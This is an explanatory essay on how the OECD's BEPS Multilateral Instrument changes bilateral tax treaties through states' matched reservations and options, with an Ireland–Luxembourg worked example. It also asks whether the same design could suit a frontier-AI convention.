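# Matched choices in the BEPS tax instrument as a model for one frontier-AI convention across many bilateral arrangements

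## Why governments wanted one treaty that could change thousands

The Multilateral Instrument (MLI) is a tax convention that changes existing bilateral tax treaties to curb the shifting of company profits to low-tax countries. States negotiated it under the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries that drafts much of the world's shared tax policy, and it has been in force since 1 July 2018. Each state that joins files a list of the treaties it wants to change and its choices about how to change them. The filings of two states together determine whether and how the treaty between them changes. States can therefore join without accepting identical terms or reopening their treaties one at a time.

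### What a tax treaty does, and how companies misuse it

A company resident in one country that earns money in another can owe tax to both. The OECD defines this double taxation as comparable taxes that two or more states impose on the same taxpayer, for the same subject matter and the same period, and regards it as an obstacle to trade and investment. The usual remedy is a bilateral tax treaty, in which two states agree which of them may tax each kind of income, and sometimes up to what rate. For example, many pairs of states agree that only the recipient's home state may tax royalties, the payments a business makes to use a patent or a brand. Negotiators mostly start from the Model Tax Convention, a template the OECD has maintained since 1963. Between 3,000 and 4,000 tax treaties are now in force worldwide.

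In every such treaty, one state promises not to collect some tax it could otherwise collect, and a company can save money by arranging to fall under the right promise. This is one form of base erosion and profit shifting (BEPS), tax planning that exploits gaps and mismatches between national rules to move profits to places with low taxes and little real business. In January 2017 the OECD estimated the lost revenue at 100 to 240 billion US dollars a year, or 4 to 10 percent of the world's corporate income tax revenue. Its page on the *BEPS Multilateral Instrument* still carries that estimate, which the OECD calls conservative.

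The form of BEPS that matters most here is treaty shopping, in which someone who lives in neither of two treaty states still gets the treaty's benefits. *INTM630260*, a page in the staff manual of the British tax authority, HMRC, gives an example. A company in the UK owes a royalty to a connected company in Country A. Under the treaty between the UK and Country A, only Country A may tax it. The company in Country A then passes the money on to an affiliate in Country B, which has little or no tax, and Country A does not tax the outgoing payment either. The UK has no treaty with Country B, so it could have withheld tax on a direct payment. If the royalty is £10 million and the withholding rate is 20 percent, the group would owe £2 million in British tax on a direct payment, but by paying through Country A it owes no British tax and close to no tax elsewhere.

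The line is harder to draw than this suggests. On the same page, HMRC describes a group that sets up a real research centre in Country A, with its own staff and its own risks, after considering Country A's treaties among other factors. That group would normally keep the treaty's benefits. The two cases differ in the purpose of the arrangement and the substance behind it, so a tax inspector has little basis for telling them apart if the treaty doesn't mention purpose.

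In its overview of *Action 6 Prevention of tax treaty abuse*, the OECD points to the bargain between the two states as well as the lost revenue. The UK gave up tax on royalties to Country A in return for concessions. Residents of Country B now get the British concession although Country B conceded nothing, so Country B has less reason to negotiate a treaty of its own.

A state cannot easily fix this leak alone. If the UK and Country A add a rule against conduit payments to their treaty, the group can look for a Country C whose treaty with the UK still lacks one. To close the route, the UK would have to revise every treaty that could serve as a conduit, and each revision needs another government's consent.

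### Why reform took a generation

States are slow to agree on changes to their bilateral tax treaties. Broekhuijsen (2017), in the Leiden doctoral thesis *A multilateral tax treaty*, attributes the delay to negotiations that need friendly relations and the commitment of both states at once. The OECD can amend its Model Tax Convention whenever its members agree, but the Model is not binding, so members adopt its new clauses when they next renegotiate a treaty, if they choose to.

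Broekhuijsen counted how many tax treaties of the OECD's twenty founding members, including their treaties with non-members, had gone unamended since each new OECD Model, as of 1 January 2013. Of the 397 treaties that predated the 1977 Model, 165 had not been amended since. The same was true of 508 of the 887 that predated the 1992 Model and 900 of the 1,158 that predated the 2000 Model. A treaty unamended since 1977 cannot contain a clause that the OECD wrote later. Amended treaties may also lack the new clauses, so these counts, if anything, understate how many treaties were out of date.

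In *The time it takes to update tax treaties*, a later study by the same group, Vergouwen and Broekhuijsen examined about 1,600 treaties of the OECD's founding members and found that treaties took 18.58 years on average to be amended. The OECD meanwhile revised its Model Tax Convention about every 4.5 years. Between 1992 and 2017 it did so about every 2.5 years, yet Vergouwen and Broekhuijsen found no sign that treaties were amended faster too.

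Many treaties had not yet had their next amendment, or even their first, so the two researchers calculated the average as if states had amended every treaty on 31 December 2019. That cuts short any wait still running, so the true average is probably longer. Broekhuijsen's earlier calculation gave 17.21 years when it left out treaties that had never been amended, and 18 years when it gave them a notional amendment date in 2013. All of these methods give an average of a little under two decades. The figure describes ordinary practice, so it doesn't show how fast states would have moved if they had all been in a hurry.

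In principle, the OECD could modernise old treaties without states having to amend them. It publishes a Commentary on its Model, and rewriting the Commentary might change how courts read treaties already in force. Vergouwen and Broekhuijsen think this may be one reason why states felt little need to amend. But Broekhuijsen, who started from about 150 judgments of courts in OECD countries, found that judges differed greatly in their readiness to apply a Commentary written after the treaty in question. A revised Commentary therefore could not reliably fill a gap in an older treaty, let alone reverse a clause.

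Ninety-nine states form 4,851 possible pairs. Not every pair has a tax treaty, but the OECD puts the actual number of treaties at more than 3,000. Changing them bilaterally would require separate talks, a separate text and two national approval procedures for each treaty.

### From action plan to treaty

In July 2013 the OECD, at the request of the G20 group of large economies, published an Action Plan with fifteen actions against BEPS. Most dealt with particular abuses. Action 15, which was meant to help implement the others, called for a study of the legal problems of a multilateral instrument that willing states could use to amend their bilateral treaties, and then for the instrument itself.

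In 2014, the OECD concluded in *Developing a Multilateral Instrument to Modify Bilateral Tax Treaties* that such an instrument was "desirable and feasible". Tax law had no exact precedent for it, though other areas of international law did. *The Effectiveness of the Multilateral Instrument in Amending the Bilateral Treaty Network* (Vergouwen, Broekhuijsen and Reijnen, 2023) traces the goal to the final report on Action 15, where governments agreed to explore an instrument with "the same effects as a simultaneous renegotiation of thousands of bilateral tax treaties". The paper notes that the OECD promised speed without saying how many years it had in mind. It applies a lenient test, under which an instrument that took longer than the bilateral average of about 18.6 years would have failed.

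G20 finance ministers approved a negotiating mandate in February 2015, and a temporary group open to all interested states began work that year. Ninety-nine countries joined as full members, while four non-state jurisdictions and seven international or regional organisations attended as observers. The group adopted the text on 24 November 2016, after six meetings. On 7 June 2017, 68 countries and jurisdictions signed it in Paris and eight more declared that they intended to, according to the OECD announcement that Austaxpolicy reproduced. The OECD then expected the first changes to treaties to take effect in early 2018, but they did not do so until 1 January 2019.

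The negotiators needed only six meetings to write a text meant to change thousands of treaties, mainly because governments had already agreed on the new tax rules. They had done so over the two years to 2015, in a package of reports that the OECD Council and the G20 leaders endorsed in November of that year. The OECD's *Explanatory Statement to the Multilateral Convention to Implement Tax Treaty Related Measures* explains that the negotiators therefore concentrated on how to fit the agreed measures into existing treaties.

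Those measures came from four of the fifteen actions. Action 2 dealt with entities and financial instruments that two countries classify differently, so that income escapes tax in both. Action 6 dealt with treaty abuse, Action 7 with companies that avoid having a taxable presence in a country where they do business, and Action 14 with disputes between tax authorities. Parts of Actions 6 and 14 were minimum standards that every participating state had agreed to meet, though each could choose how. Against treaty shopping, for example, a state had three options. It could adopt a principal purpose test, which lets a tax authority refuse a treaty's benefits if obtaining them was one of the main purposes of an arrangement. It could combine that test with a limitation on benefits rule, which restricts benefits to residents who meet listed conditions. Or it could adopt a detailed limitation on benefits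 rule with a separate safeguard against conduits like the one in Country A.

*A Mandate for the Development of a Multilateral Instrument* (2015) ruled out reopening questions that the OECD's tax committee and the G20 had settled. The group began discussions before the final package came out, but the mandate reserved that early period for matters such as the preamble, languages and the relation to existing treaties.

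One subject, binding arbitration of tax disputes, did not follow this order. Under binding arbitration, independent arbitrators decide a case that two tax authorities cannot settle. The 2015 package left the treaty negotiators to write these rules from scratch, so they had to settle both the substance and how to deliver it. Only 27 of the 99 countries joined the sub-group that did so. It needed five meetings for this one topic, and the result was an optional part of the instrument that 25 signatories had taken up by the signing ceremony. Arbitration was bound to be contentious because it takes tax decisions out of a government's hands, so the lack of prior agreement on substance cannot fully explain the low participation.

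The mandate also records that giving states more freedom to decline provisions would lead more of them to join, but might reduce what the instrument achieved among those that did. The OECD described this as a balance to strike during the negotiation, without saying where it should lie.

### Signing, ratifying and reserving

A reader needs some ordinary treaty law to understand how the negotiators reached their agreement. Most of it is in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which the Foreign and Commonwealth Office published in 1980, the year it entered into force.

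A state usually joins a large treaty in two steps, signature and then ratification. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind the state to perform it. The signatory must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Ratification is the formal act by which the state consents to be bound, often after a vote in its parliament. A state that has consented, and for which the treaty is in force, is a party. For the tax instrument, states send their ratifications and other filings to the Secretary-General of the OECD, who receives and publishes them as the treaty's depositary. Years can pass between the two steps. Argentina signed on the first day, in June 2017, and ratified in September 2025, according to the OECD's list of signatories and parties. The instrument entered into force for Argentina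 in January 2026. Montenegro took six months, signing in November 2025 and ratifying in May 2026, as Bloomberg Tax reported in *OECD Announces Montenegro Deposits Ratification Instrument for MLI* (2026).

A reservation is a state's formal statement, made when it signs or ratifies a treaty, that some provision will not apply to it or will apply only in altered form. Article 19 of the Vienna Convention permits a reservation unless the treaty forbids it, the treaty allows only certain other reservations, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Under Article 20, a reservation that the treaty expressly authorises does not need other states' acceptance unless the treaty requires it. In most other cases, each state decides for itself whether to accept or object, and silence counts as acceptance after twelve months.

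Article 21 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes the effect of a reservation mutual. For example, a treaty among states A, B and C might oblige each party to answer the others' tax enquiries within thirty days. If A makes a valid reservation against that clause and B and C accept it, A and B do not owe each other answers within thirty days, and neither do A and C. The rule still applies in full between B and C. One text therefore creates different obligations for different pairs of states, without any special mechanism.

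Article 20 also makes an exception for treaties negotiated by a limited number of states, where it appears that each consented only on condition that all of them would apply the whole treaty. A reservation to such a treaty needs every party's acceptance.

The tax instrument builds on the ordinary rule on reservations and narrows it. Each article lists the only reservations it permits, and these leave little room to escape the minimum standards. A party that uses a reservation to opt out of a provision does so towards all other parties, not just selected ones. Parties also file lists of treaties and choices of options, and general treaty law has no ready-made system for these filings.

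### The question for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, instead of a single one such as recognising faces. A model at the frontier this year may fall well behind it the next, so a treaty that defined its scope by naming models or setting a level of performance would become outdated even faster than the tax treaties did.

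States that want rules for frontier AI models face a choice similar to the one the tax negotiators faced. They can negotiate in pairs, which lets each pair settle what it can agree on but produces a patchwork that is slow to amend. Or they can seek one text for everybody and risk either losing states that dislike part of it or weakening it until they all sign. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply the tax instrument's approach to AI. Could a single convention on frontier AI work through many bilateral arrangements, with each pair of states bound by the provisions both have chosen?

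## How two states' choices decide which provisions apply

*The MLI*, by De Sutter and Tamai, two Deloitte tax advisers in Luxembourg, explains that a provision of the tax instrument applies between two states only if both ratify the instrument, select their bilateral treaty and adopt the same provision. It allows for asymmetry in specific cases, but there are more of these than its summary implies. Many provisions apply to a government that has taken no position on them, and one set of options can apply to the residents of only one of the two states.

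The two states' filings determine which provisions apply. The depositary publishes the filings but does not rule on how they fit together. Each article of the instrument has its own rules for reading them. Articles 3 to 17 contain the tax rules and the ordinary dispute procedure, and Articles 18 to 26 cover arbitration. Saudi Arabia's tax authority, GAZT, reprinted the text as *Multilateral Convention to Implement Tax Treaty Related Measures* (2020).

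### Joining and listing

The instrument changes only covered agreements. Under Article 2, a bilateral treaty is covered if it is in force, the instrument is in force for both states, and both have listed the treaty with the depositary as one they want to change. Ireland repeated this test in its own law. The statute underlying the *Multilateral Convention to Implement Tax Treaty Related Measures Order 2018* (Irish Statute Book, 2018) allows a change to an Irish tax treaty only if the other government has completed its ratification and has also listed the treaty.

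Ireland's list names 71 treaties, but the instrument could not change some of them when Ireland filed the list. One is with the United States, which is not among the participants listed on the Dutch government's page on the instrument, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Multilateral Convention to Implement Tax Treaty Related Measures*. Another, with Ghana, had been signed in February 2018 but was not yet in force.

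A state may also leave a treaty off its list. The OECD expected this where two states had recently renegotiated a treaty to include the BEPS measures, or were doing so. An OECD review noted that Ireland did not list its treaties with Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Ireland agreed changes to those treaties bilaterally. Because most reservations cover all of a state's partners, the list is the main way a government can treat one partner differently from the others. But leaving a treaty off either state's list excludes it from all of the instrument's provisions.

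When a state signs, it submits either its reservations and notifications or a provisional list of the ones it expects to make, and it settles them when it ratifies. Algeria, for example, supplied a provisional list when it signed in June 2024, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Partners can therefore work out the likely result before either state has to apply it. A state can also take separate positions for a territory whose foreign relations it conducts, as China did by filing one list for itself and another for Hong Kong.

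Article 39 obliges the depositary to keep public lists of covered agreements, reservations and notifications. The OECD also runs an online database that compares states' choices. De Sutter and Tamai recommend it because working out the result by hand is complicated.

### Provisions that apply unless a state opts out

Most of the tax provisions, including Article 14, apply to a covered agreement unless one of the two states has reserved against them. Under many treaties a building site becomes a permanent establishment, the treaty term for a taxable presence, only after it has existed for a set time, which is six months in the treaty between Ireland and Luxembourg. A construction group can stay under that limit by having one company work on the site for four months and a sister company finish the job in another four. Article 14 adds such periods together if each is longer than thirty days,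 so the group's time on site would count as eight months and the host country could tax its profits there.

A government that accepts Article 14 makes no reservation against it. If either of two governments reserves, the article does not apply between them, because under Article 28(3) a reservation changes the instrument for the reserving state in its relations with another party and "to the same extent for the other Party". A state therefore cannot protect its own construction companies from Article 14 abroad while applying it to foreign companies at home.

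Ireland used a reservation of this kind against Article 12. Under that article, a company has a permanent establishment in a country where someone acting for it habitually plays the principal role in winning contracts that the company then routinely concludes without material changes. The rule is aimed at groups whose local staff do the selling while a foreign affiliate signs. International Tax Review's *Ireland signs multilateral instrument* explained that Ireland's partners cannot use the rule in their treaties with Ireland, even if they have adopted it themselves. Ireland kept the rule out of all its treaties because its Department of Finance was waiting for the OECD to settle how much profit would belong to such an establishment.

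For many articles, a state can also limit its reservation to treaties that already contain a certain type of clause. Article 4, for example, deals with companies that count as resident in both states. Ireland reserved against it for its treaties with Botswana, Bulgaria, Canada, Thailand, the United States and Vietnam, because those treaties already required the two tax authorities to try to agree on a single country of residence. Ireland had to name the six treaties and the relevant clauses in its filing. Under Article 28(8), such a reservation does not cover a treaty that the state failed to name, so a government cannot later extend it to another treaty.

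Some provisions work only by changing an existing treaty clause or filling a gap in the treaty. These apply only if neither state has made a reservation against them and both identify the clause or gap in their notifications.

### Provisions that both states must choose

By contrast, arbitration under Article 18 applies between two states only if both have notified the depositary that they want it. Both must also opt in to the simplified limitation on benefits rule in Article 7, a ready-made list of conditions for claiming treaty benefits. Individuals qualify under this rule, as do companies whose main class of shares trades regularly on a recognised stock exchange, and entities at least half owned by such residents. Other companies can qualify for income connected with a business they actively run at home, but managing a holding company or financing other members of the group does not count.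 The conduit company in HMRC's royalty example would normally fail because it does little except pass money to an affiliate in Country B.

Either state can keep a provision out under an opt-out rule or an opt-in rule, but the rules have different effects when a government takes no position. Article 14 is opt-out, so it enters that government's treaties, while arbitration is opt-in and does not. The instrument's drafters chose which provisions would apply by default, and the drafters of a frontier-AI convention would have to make the same choice for each duty.

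Article 13 offers two options, and each applies only if both states choose it. Many treaties list activities that do not create a permanent establishment, such as keeping a warehouse or a purchasing office. Option A keeps those exemptions only for activities that are preparatory or auxiliary to the company's main business, so a large retailer whose main business is delivering goods from a warehouse might owe tax where the warehouse stands. Option B leaves the listed activities exempt even if they are central to the business, unless the treaty already says otherwise. If one state picks A and the other picks B, neither applies and the treaty's existing list stays unchanged.

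### Different choices for each state's own residents

Article 5 leaves much more room for states to disagree. It covers the methods a state uses to relieve its residents of double taxation, mainly exemption and credit. Under the exemption method, the home state does not tax income that the other state may tax. Under the credit method, it taxes the income but subtracts the tax paid abroad from its own tax. Exemption can leave income untaxed if the other state does not tax it either.

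The article offers three ways to close this gap. Under Option A, the home state stops exempting income that the other state, because of the treaty, exempts or taxes at a limited rate. Option B withdraws the exemption for dividends that the payer could deduct from its taxable profits in the other state. Option C replaces exemption with a credit more generally. A state can pick one option or none. If two states pick differently, each applies its own option to its own residents.

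Suppose state X chooses Option A and state Y chooses nothing. A company in X earns 100 in Y. The treaty caps Y's tax at 5 percent, so Y collects 5. X's tax rate is 20 percent, but before the change X exempted the income, so the company paid 5 in total. X now charges 20, subtracts the 5 and collects 15. A company in Y that earns income in X still gets whatever relief the old treaty gave it.

This can work one-sidedly because each option concerns how a state treats its own taxpayers, so the partner does not have to change anything. The partner may still object, because if Y keeps its tax low to attract investors from X, the benefit goes to X's treasury under Option A. The article therefore gives the partner some control. A state that chooses no option may reserve against the whole article, and a state that does not choose Option C may refuse to let its partner use it. Both reservations can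 be limited to particular treaties, which is unusual in the instrument.

### When one state's choice is enough

For a few provisions, one government can bring a rule into the treaty if the other does not object. One such rule, in Article 23, covers confidentiality in arbitration. Before the proceedings begin, the taxpayer who brought the case and their advisers must promise in writing not to disclose what they learn from the tax authorities or the arbitrators. If one of them seriously breaches the promise, the case ends.

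The partner can prevent this by reserving against the rule, for all of its treaties or only for some. If the state that wanted confidentiality would rather have no arbitration with that partner than arbitration without a promise of confidentiality, Article 23(7) lets it make a further reservation that excludes the instrument's arbitration procedure from their treaty.

One state's filing can also add text to a different article. Article 11 confirms that a treaty generally does not limit a state's right to tax its own residents. If either state opts out of Article 11, the instrument adds a sentence to Article 3 that protects the same right within that article's scope. Article 3 covers partnerships and other entities whose income the law attributes to their members. The added sentence applies even to the state that opted out of Article 11, unless that state also opts out of the relevant part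 of Article 3.

### Reservations that depend on the partner

Some reservations take effect only if the partner has made a particular choice. Under Article 4, when a company is resident in both states, the two tax authorities must try to agree on a single state of residence. If they cannot, the company gets only the treaty benefits that the authorities agree to allow. A state may reserve under Article 4(3)(e) to deny the company even those benefits. Under Article 4(3)(f), another state may refuse to apply Article 4 with any party that has made that reservation.

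If neither state has made the stricter reservation, the standard version of Article 4 applies. If only one has, the stricter version applies to both, because reservations are mutual, unless the other has filed the conditional refusal. In that case, Article 4 does not apply between them. Ireland's government accepted the new rule in general but filed the refusal, preferring to keep the old treaty text with any partner that insisted on the stricter version.

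The choice between two kinds of arbitration works in a similar way. In the standard kind, each tax authority proposes an outcome, usually an amount of money, and a panel of three arbitrators picks one of the two proposals without giving reasons. A state may instead reserve the right to use a panel that reaches its own decision and explains it. A state that prefers the standard kind can accept this or reserve against both kinds with any partner that has asked for the explained decision. If it reserves against both, arbitration between the two states does not start until their tax authorities have agreed on a procedure.

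These conditional filings let a state say in advance how it will respond to positions it has not yet seen. They spare the two governments a negotiation, but they also make it impossible to interpret one state's filing alone. For example, whether Article 4 applies to a given Irish treaty depends on the partner's list as well as Ireland's.

### Objections to limits on arbitration

The reservations described so far have fixed wording and need no other state's consent. A state that opts into arbitration may also write its own reservations about which cases are eligible. Because it can exclude whatever it likes, its partners may object. Under Article 28(2), a partner can object until twelve months after the depositary's notice of the reservation or until the day it ratifies the instrument, whichever is later. If it does not object by then, it has accepted the reservation. If it objects, the whole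 arbitration part does not apply between the two states.

The Dutch Treaty Database lists no objections from the roughly ninety participants in its table, which has entries up to at least November 2024. States may have found each other's limits reasonable, or some may have disliked a limit but preferred restricted arbitration to none, since an objection would have removed arbitration altogether.

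### Minimum standards and the exits from them

With this much freedom, states could have joined without changing anything that mattered. The negotiators prevented this for the two minimum standards, on treaty abuse and dispute resolution, by restricting which reservations a state may make. Article 28(1) lists the provisions that permit reservations and rules out all other reservations, except those limiting which cases can go to arbitration. The list generally includes a complete opt-out for an ordinary provision, but a state may opt out of a minimum standard only if its treaties already meet the standard or it undertakes to meet it in another way.

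To address treaty abuse, the instrument adds preamble text stating that the two states do not intend to create opportunities for tax avoidance, including by treaty shopping. A state may decline this text only for treaties whose preambles already state such an intention. The instrument also adds a principal purpose test, which a state may decline for treaties that already have one. Under Article 7(15)(a), a state may also decline the test if it intends to adopt a detailed limitation on benefits rule, together with either a principal purpose test or rules against conduits.

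Reservations are mutual, so if X uses that last exit and Y has accepted the principal purpose test, the test drops out of the treaty for both. X's detailed rule does not replace it, because the instrument contains no text for such a rule and the two states have to write it themselves. Article 7(15) therefore requires them to "endeavor to reach a mutually satisfactory solution" that meets the minimum standard. This is only a duty to try, with no deadline or fallback, so the treaty may operate without either rule while the two governments negotiate.

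Disagreement about the simplified limitation on benefits rule has more possible outcomes. Suppose that X has chosen the rule and Y has not:

- Y may agree to let both states apply the rule when they grant benefits.
- Y may agree to let X apply it alone. Residents of Y who claim benefits from X then face the simplified rule as well as the principal purpose test, while residents of X who claim benefits from Y face only the purpose test.
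- Y may agree to neither. The simplified rule then stays out, and the principal purpose test applies by itself.
- In that last situation, X may have reserved under Article 7(16) against applying any of Article 7 with such partners. The two states must then try to negotiate a solution that meets the standard.

A state that wants a limitation on benefits rule can also accept the principal purpose test and declare in its filing that it regards the test as an interim measure and that it intends to negotiate such a rule bilaterally where possible.

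The second standard concerns the mutual agreement procedure. A taxpayer who believes that one or both states have taxed it contrary to the treaty complains to a tax authority, which tries to settle the matter with the other state's authority. Article 16 lets the taxpayer complain to either authority, gives it at least three years to do so, and requires the states to carry out any settlement even if a domestic time limit has passed. Each requirement has its own opt-out. For example, a state may insist that taxpayers complain to the authority of their home country, but that authority must then notify or consult the other one whenever it considers a complaint unjustified. A state may avoid the rule on time limits if it is willing to accept a bilateral clause that sets a deadline for either state to adjust a company's profits, since the states would then have fewer late adjustments to reverse.

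De Sutter and Tamai also count Article 17 as a minimum standard. It requires a state to reduce its tax on a company when the other state has increased the taxable profits of an affiliate because the two companies did not deal with each other at market prices. The OECD names only treaty abuse and dispute resolution as minimum standards, but opting out of Article 17 is nearly as hard. A state must show that its treaty already has such a clause, commit to making the adjustment or trying to resolve the case anyway, or accept a similar clause in bilateral talks.

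The exits depend partly on promises, and the Inclusive Framework on BEPS, the group of countries and jurisdictions that oversees the whole package, checks whether states keep them. It reviews whether each treaty meets the standard, including treaties that two states have amended without the instrument. Ireland met the treaty-abuse standard mainly by accepting the new preamble and the principal purpose test. In one review, the OECD found that 26 of Ireland's 73 treaties in force complied, including the treaty with Luxembourg. In two others, it counted 40 of 73 and 55 of 74.

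The differences between these figures are weak evidence about Irish policy. A treaty that relies on the instrument complies only once the provisions have taken effect, so the partner must have ratified the instrument and listed the treaty. Ireland could also comply through bilateral agreements. It signed one with Germany that met the standard, and similar agreements with the Netherlands and Switzerland began to take effect in January 2021. The reviews of treaty abuse check which rules a treaty contains, not how often tax inspectors use them.

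### The comparison for Ireland and Luxembourg

Ireland and Luxembourg signed their tax treaty in 1972 and amended it in 2014. Ireland ratified the instrument in January 2019 and Luxembourg in April, so it was in force for both from 1 August 2019. Revenue, the Irish tax authority, then consulted its counterpart in Luxembourg and published the *Synthesised Text of the MLI and the Convention*, which sets the applicable provisions beside the old articles and records the two authorities' shared understanding of what changed. It does not replace the legal texts, and it depends on the positions the two states filed when they ratified.

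The filing in the Irish Statute Book shows Ireland's choices on Articles 3 to 6, and De Sutter and Tamai report Luxembourg's main ones. We can infer most of the others from the result. Arbitration, for example, could apply only if both states had chosen it. In the table, "at least one" means the result shows that a state made a reservation but not which one.

| Provision | Choices by the two states | Result |
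|---|---|---|
| Article 2: listing | Both listed the treaty | The instrument can change it |
| Article 3(1): income earned through partnerships and similar entities | Neither opted out | Applies, with the added sentence on taxing one's own residents |
| Article 3(2): limit on relief for certain taxes that the other state charges its own residents | Ireland reserved | Does not apply |
| Article 4: companies resident in both states | Ireland accepted it, except with partners that chose the stricter version | Does not apply, most likely because of a reservation by Luxembourg |
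| Article 5: relief from double taxation | Luxembourg chose Option A; Ireland chose nothing and did not reserve | Option A applies to residents of Luxembourg only |
| Article 6(1): preamble against tax avoidance | Neither used the exit | Replaces the old wording |
| Article 6(3): preamble on economic relations | Both chose it | Applies |
| Article 7(1): principal purpose test | Neither used an exit | Applies |
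| Article 7(4): relief for taxpayers who fail that test | Both chose it | Applies |
| Article 7(6): simplified limitation on benefits rule | The two did not both choose it | Does not apply |
| Article 8: minimum holding period for reduced tax on dividends | At least one reserved, or did not identify the existing clause | Does not apply |
| Article 9: sales of shares in companies that mainly own land | The treaty has no clause for the basic rule to alter, and the two did not both choose the optional one | Does not apply |
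| Article 10: low-taxed branches in third countries | At least one reserved | Does not apply |
| Article 11: right to tax one's own residents | At least one reserved | Does not apply |
| Article 12: sales staff and agents | Ireland reserved | Does not apply |
| Article 13: activities that create no taxable presence | Both chose Option B | Option B applies |
| Article 13(4): businesses split into small exempt pieces | At least one reserved | Does not apply |
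| Article 14: splitting up building contracts | At least one reserved | Does not apply |
| Article 16: mutual agreement procedure | Neither used an exit | Replaces the old rule that taxpayers complain to their home state's authority; adds the three-year period and the rule on domestic time limits |
| Article 17: matching adjustments to affiliates' profits | Neither opted out | Applies |
| Articles 18 to 26: arbitration | Both chose it | Applies, with limits |
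| Article 23(5): confidentiality in arbitration | At least one chose it and neither blocked it | Applies |
| Article 24(2): setting aside an arbitration decision by agreement | The two did not both choose it | Does not apply |

The entry for Article 4 shows why the partner's filing matters. Ireland told the depositary that its treaty with Luxembourg has no rule for choosing between two countries of residence, a gap Article 4 could fill. O'Meara and Glavey, in *Ireland*, listed the new residence test among the key changes when Ireland signed in 2017. Ireland's filing excludes Article 4 from this treaty only if Luxembourg chose the stricter version. The likeliest reason the article does not apply is that Luxembourg either made that choice or rejected the article altogether.

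Article 13 changed the two states' treaty less than its presence there might imply, because the treaty did not take up the stricter reform, Option A. International Tax Review's *Ireland adopts prudent approach to MLI implementation* explained that Ireland did not want a requirement that the listed activities be preparatory or auxiliary, and Option B does not impose one. The treaty still exempts a place that a company uses solely to store, display or deliver its goods. Option B adds an exemption for activities that the treaty did not list, or for a combination of activities, if they are preparatory or auxiliary.

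Option A under Article 5 changed more, though only for Luxembourg. Under the 1972 treaty, Luxembourg generally exempted its residents' income if the treaty allowed Ireland to tax it. Luxembourg no longer has to exempt the income where Ireland applies the treaty to exempt it or to limit the rate of tax. If Ireland limits the rate, Luxembourg may tax the income but must subtract the Irish tax from its own. Ireland already used the credit method and chose no option, so nothing changes for its residents.

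Arbitration applies in a restricted form. A taxpayer can ask for it if the two authorities have not settled a case within two years. The arbitrators follow the standard procedure and choose between the authorities' proposals. At least one of the states made a reservation excluding any issue that a court in either country has already decided.

Ireland added two limits in its own words, excluding cases that involve penalties for deliberate wrongdoing by the taxpayer and cases in which it has applied its domestic anti-avoidance rules. Luxembourg could have objected, but then it would have had no arbitration with Ireland under the instrument. A company in Luxembourg that disputes Ireland's use of those rules can therefore ask the two tax authorities to negotiate, but it cannot go to arbitration if the authorities fail to agree.

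## How a matched provision changes the bilateral treaty, and how states revise or leave

The words of the 1972 tax treaty between Ireland and Luxembourg stayed the same when the two states made matching choices on the principal purpose test. Two states usually revise a tax treaty with an amending protocol, a short treaty that adds or deletes text in the older one. The tax instrument instead applies alongside the older treaty and changes its effect, so companies, tax inspectors and judges have to read the two together.

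The main alternative was to amend the text of each bilateral treaty directly. According to Pötgens, Austry and colleagues, in *Interpretation under the Multilateral Instrument (MLI)*, states would have had to decide for each treaty whether and how to write in each measure. Direct amendment would also have caused language problems. The instrument is authentic in English and French, while the treaty between Austria and Italy is authentic in German and Italian, so that treaty could have ended up partly in one pair of languages and partly in the other.

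### What happens to the old clause

Many of the instrument's provisions address subjects the older treaties already cover. A compatibility clause determines whether a new provision replaces the old one, changes it or fills a gap. To make the result clear, each state usually notifies the depositary of the article and paragraph numbers of the old clauses in its treaties. For some provisions, it reports the treaties that lack such a clause. The OECD distinguishes four wordings of the compatibility clause, and the effect of the notifications depends on which one a provision uses.

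Some provisions, such as Article 12 on sales staff and agents, apply "in place of" an old clause. Older treaties typically treat an agent as a taxable presence only if the agent habitually concludes contracts in the company's name, and Article 12 substitutes a wider test. If both states notify the old clause, the wider test replaces it. Otherwise the old clause stays, even if neither state made a reservation against Article 12. Article 12 does not add the test to a treaty that never had such a clause.

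Other provisions "apply to" or "modify" an old clause, which stays in the treaty but has a different scope. Article 13(4) does this to the lists of activities that create no taxable presence. Suppose a foreign retailer splits its local business between a warehouse and a purchasing office, each exempt on its own. Article 13(4) withdraws the exemptions if the two places serve one cohesive business and together do more than preparatory or auxiliary work, but only if both states have notified the list.

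A third group of provisions applies "in the absence of" an existing clause, so states notify that their treaty lacks one. An example is the rule in Article 16 that tax authorities must carry out a settlement even if a domestic time limit has passed. If both states notify that their treaty lacks this rule, the instrument adds it. If only one or neither does, the instrument does not add the rule, even if the treaty lacks it.

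Under these three wordings, a state can keep a provision out of a treaty by failing to notify. The OECD expects parties to use best efforts to identify every relevant clause and not to list them selectively, but an omission has the same effect whether it is accidental or deliberate. Article 5, on relief from double taxation, is an exception. Each state's option concerns its own residents, so only the state that chose the option needs to notify.

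Most of the instrument's articles on tax rules use the fourth wording, "in place of or in the absence of". Once the two states' choices bring such a provision into their treaty, it applies whatever they notified about the old clause. The notifications affect only how much of the old clause remains in force. For example, if both states notify an existing purpose test, the principal purpose test replaces it. If only one or neither does, the new test still applies and overrides the old one where the two are incompatible. If the treaty had no purpose test, the instrument in effect adds one.

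When two states' notifications differ, they can end up applying the same treaty differently. The treaty between the UK and India contained three purpose tests narrower than the principal purpose test, and Pötgens and colleagues report that the UK notified them but India did not. In the text that the UK published, the principal purpose test replaces all three, but in India they may continue to apply. The principal purpose test has an escape clause that lets a taxpayer keep a benefit if granting it would accord with the object and purpose of the relevant treaty provisions. A taxpayer who relies on that clause might therefore succeed in one country and fail in the other.

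### The later-treaty rule and the common model

The fourth wording follows Article 30(3) of the Vienna Convention. When all the parties to a treaty join a later one on the same subject and keep the first in force, the earlier treaty applies only to the extent that it is compatible with the later one. Under Article 30(4), a state that joined only the earlier treaty is unaffected. The instrument therefore leaves a party's treaties with states that have not joined, such as the United States, unchanged.

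The negotiators could have relied on this rule throughout, but it applies only when there is a conflict, and states can disagree about what counts as one. For example, they could disagree about whether a stricter purpose test conflicts with a more lenient one. An inspector could apply both, but the lenient test's escape clause would then have no effect.

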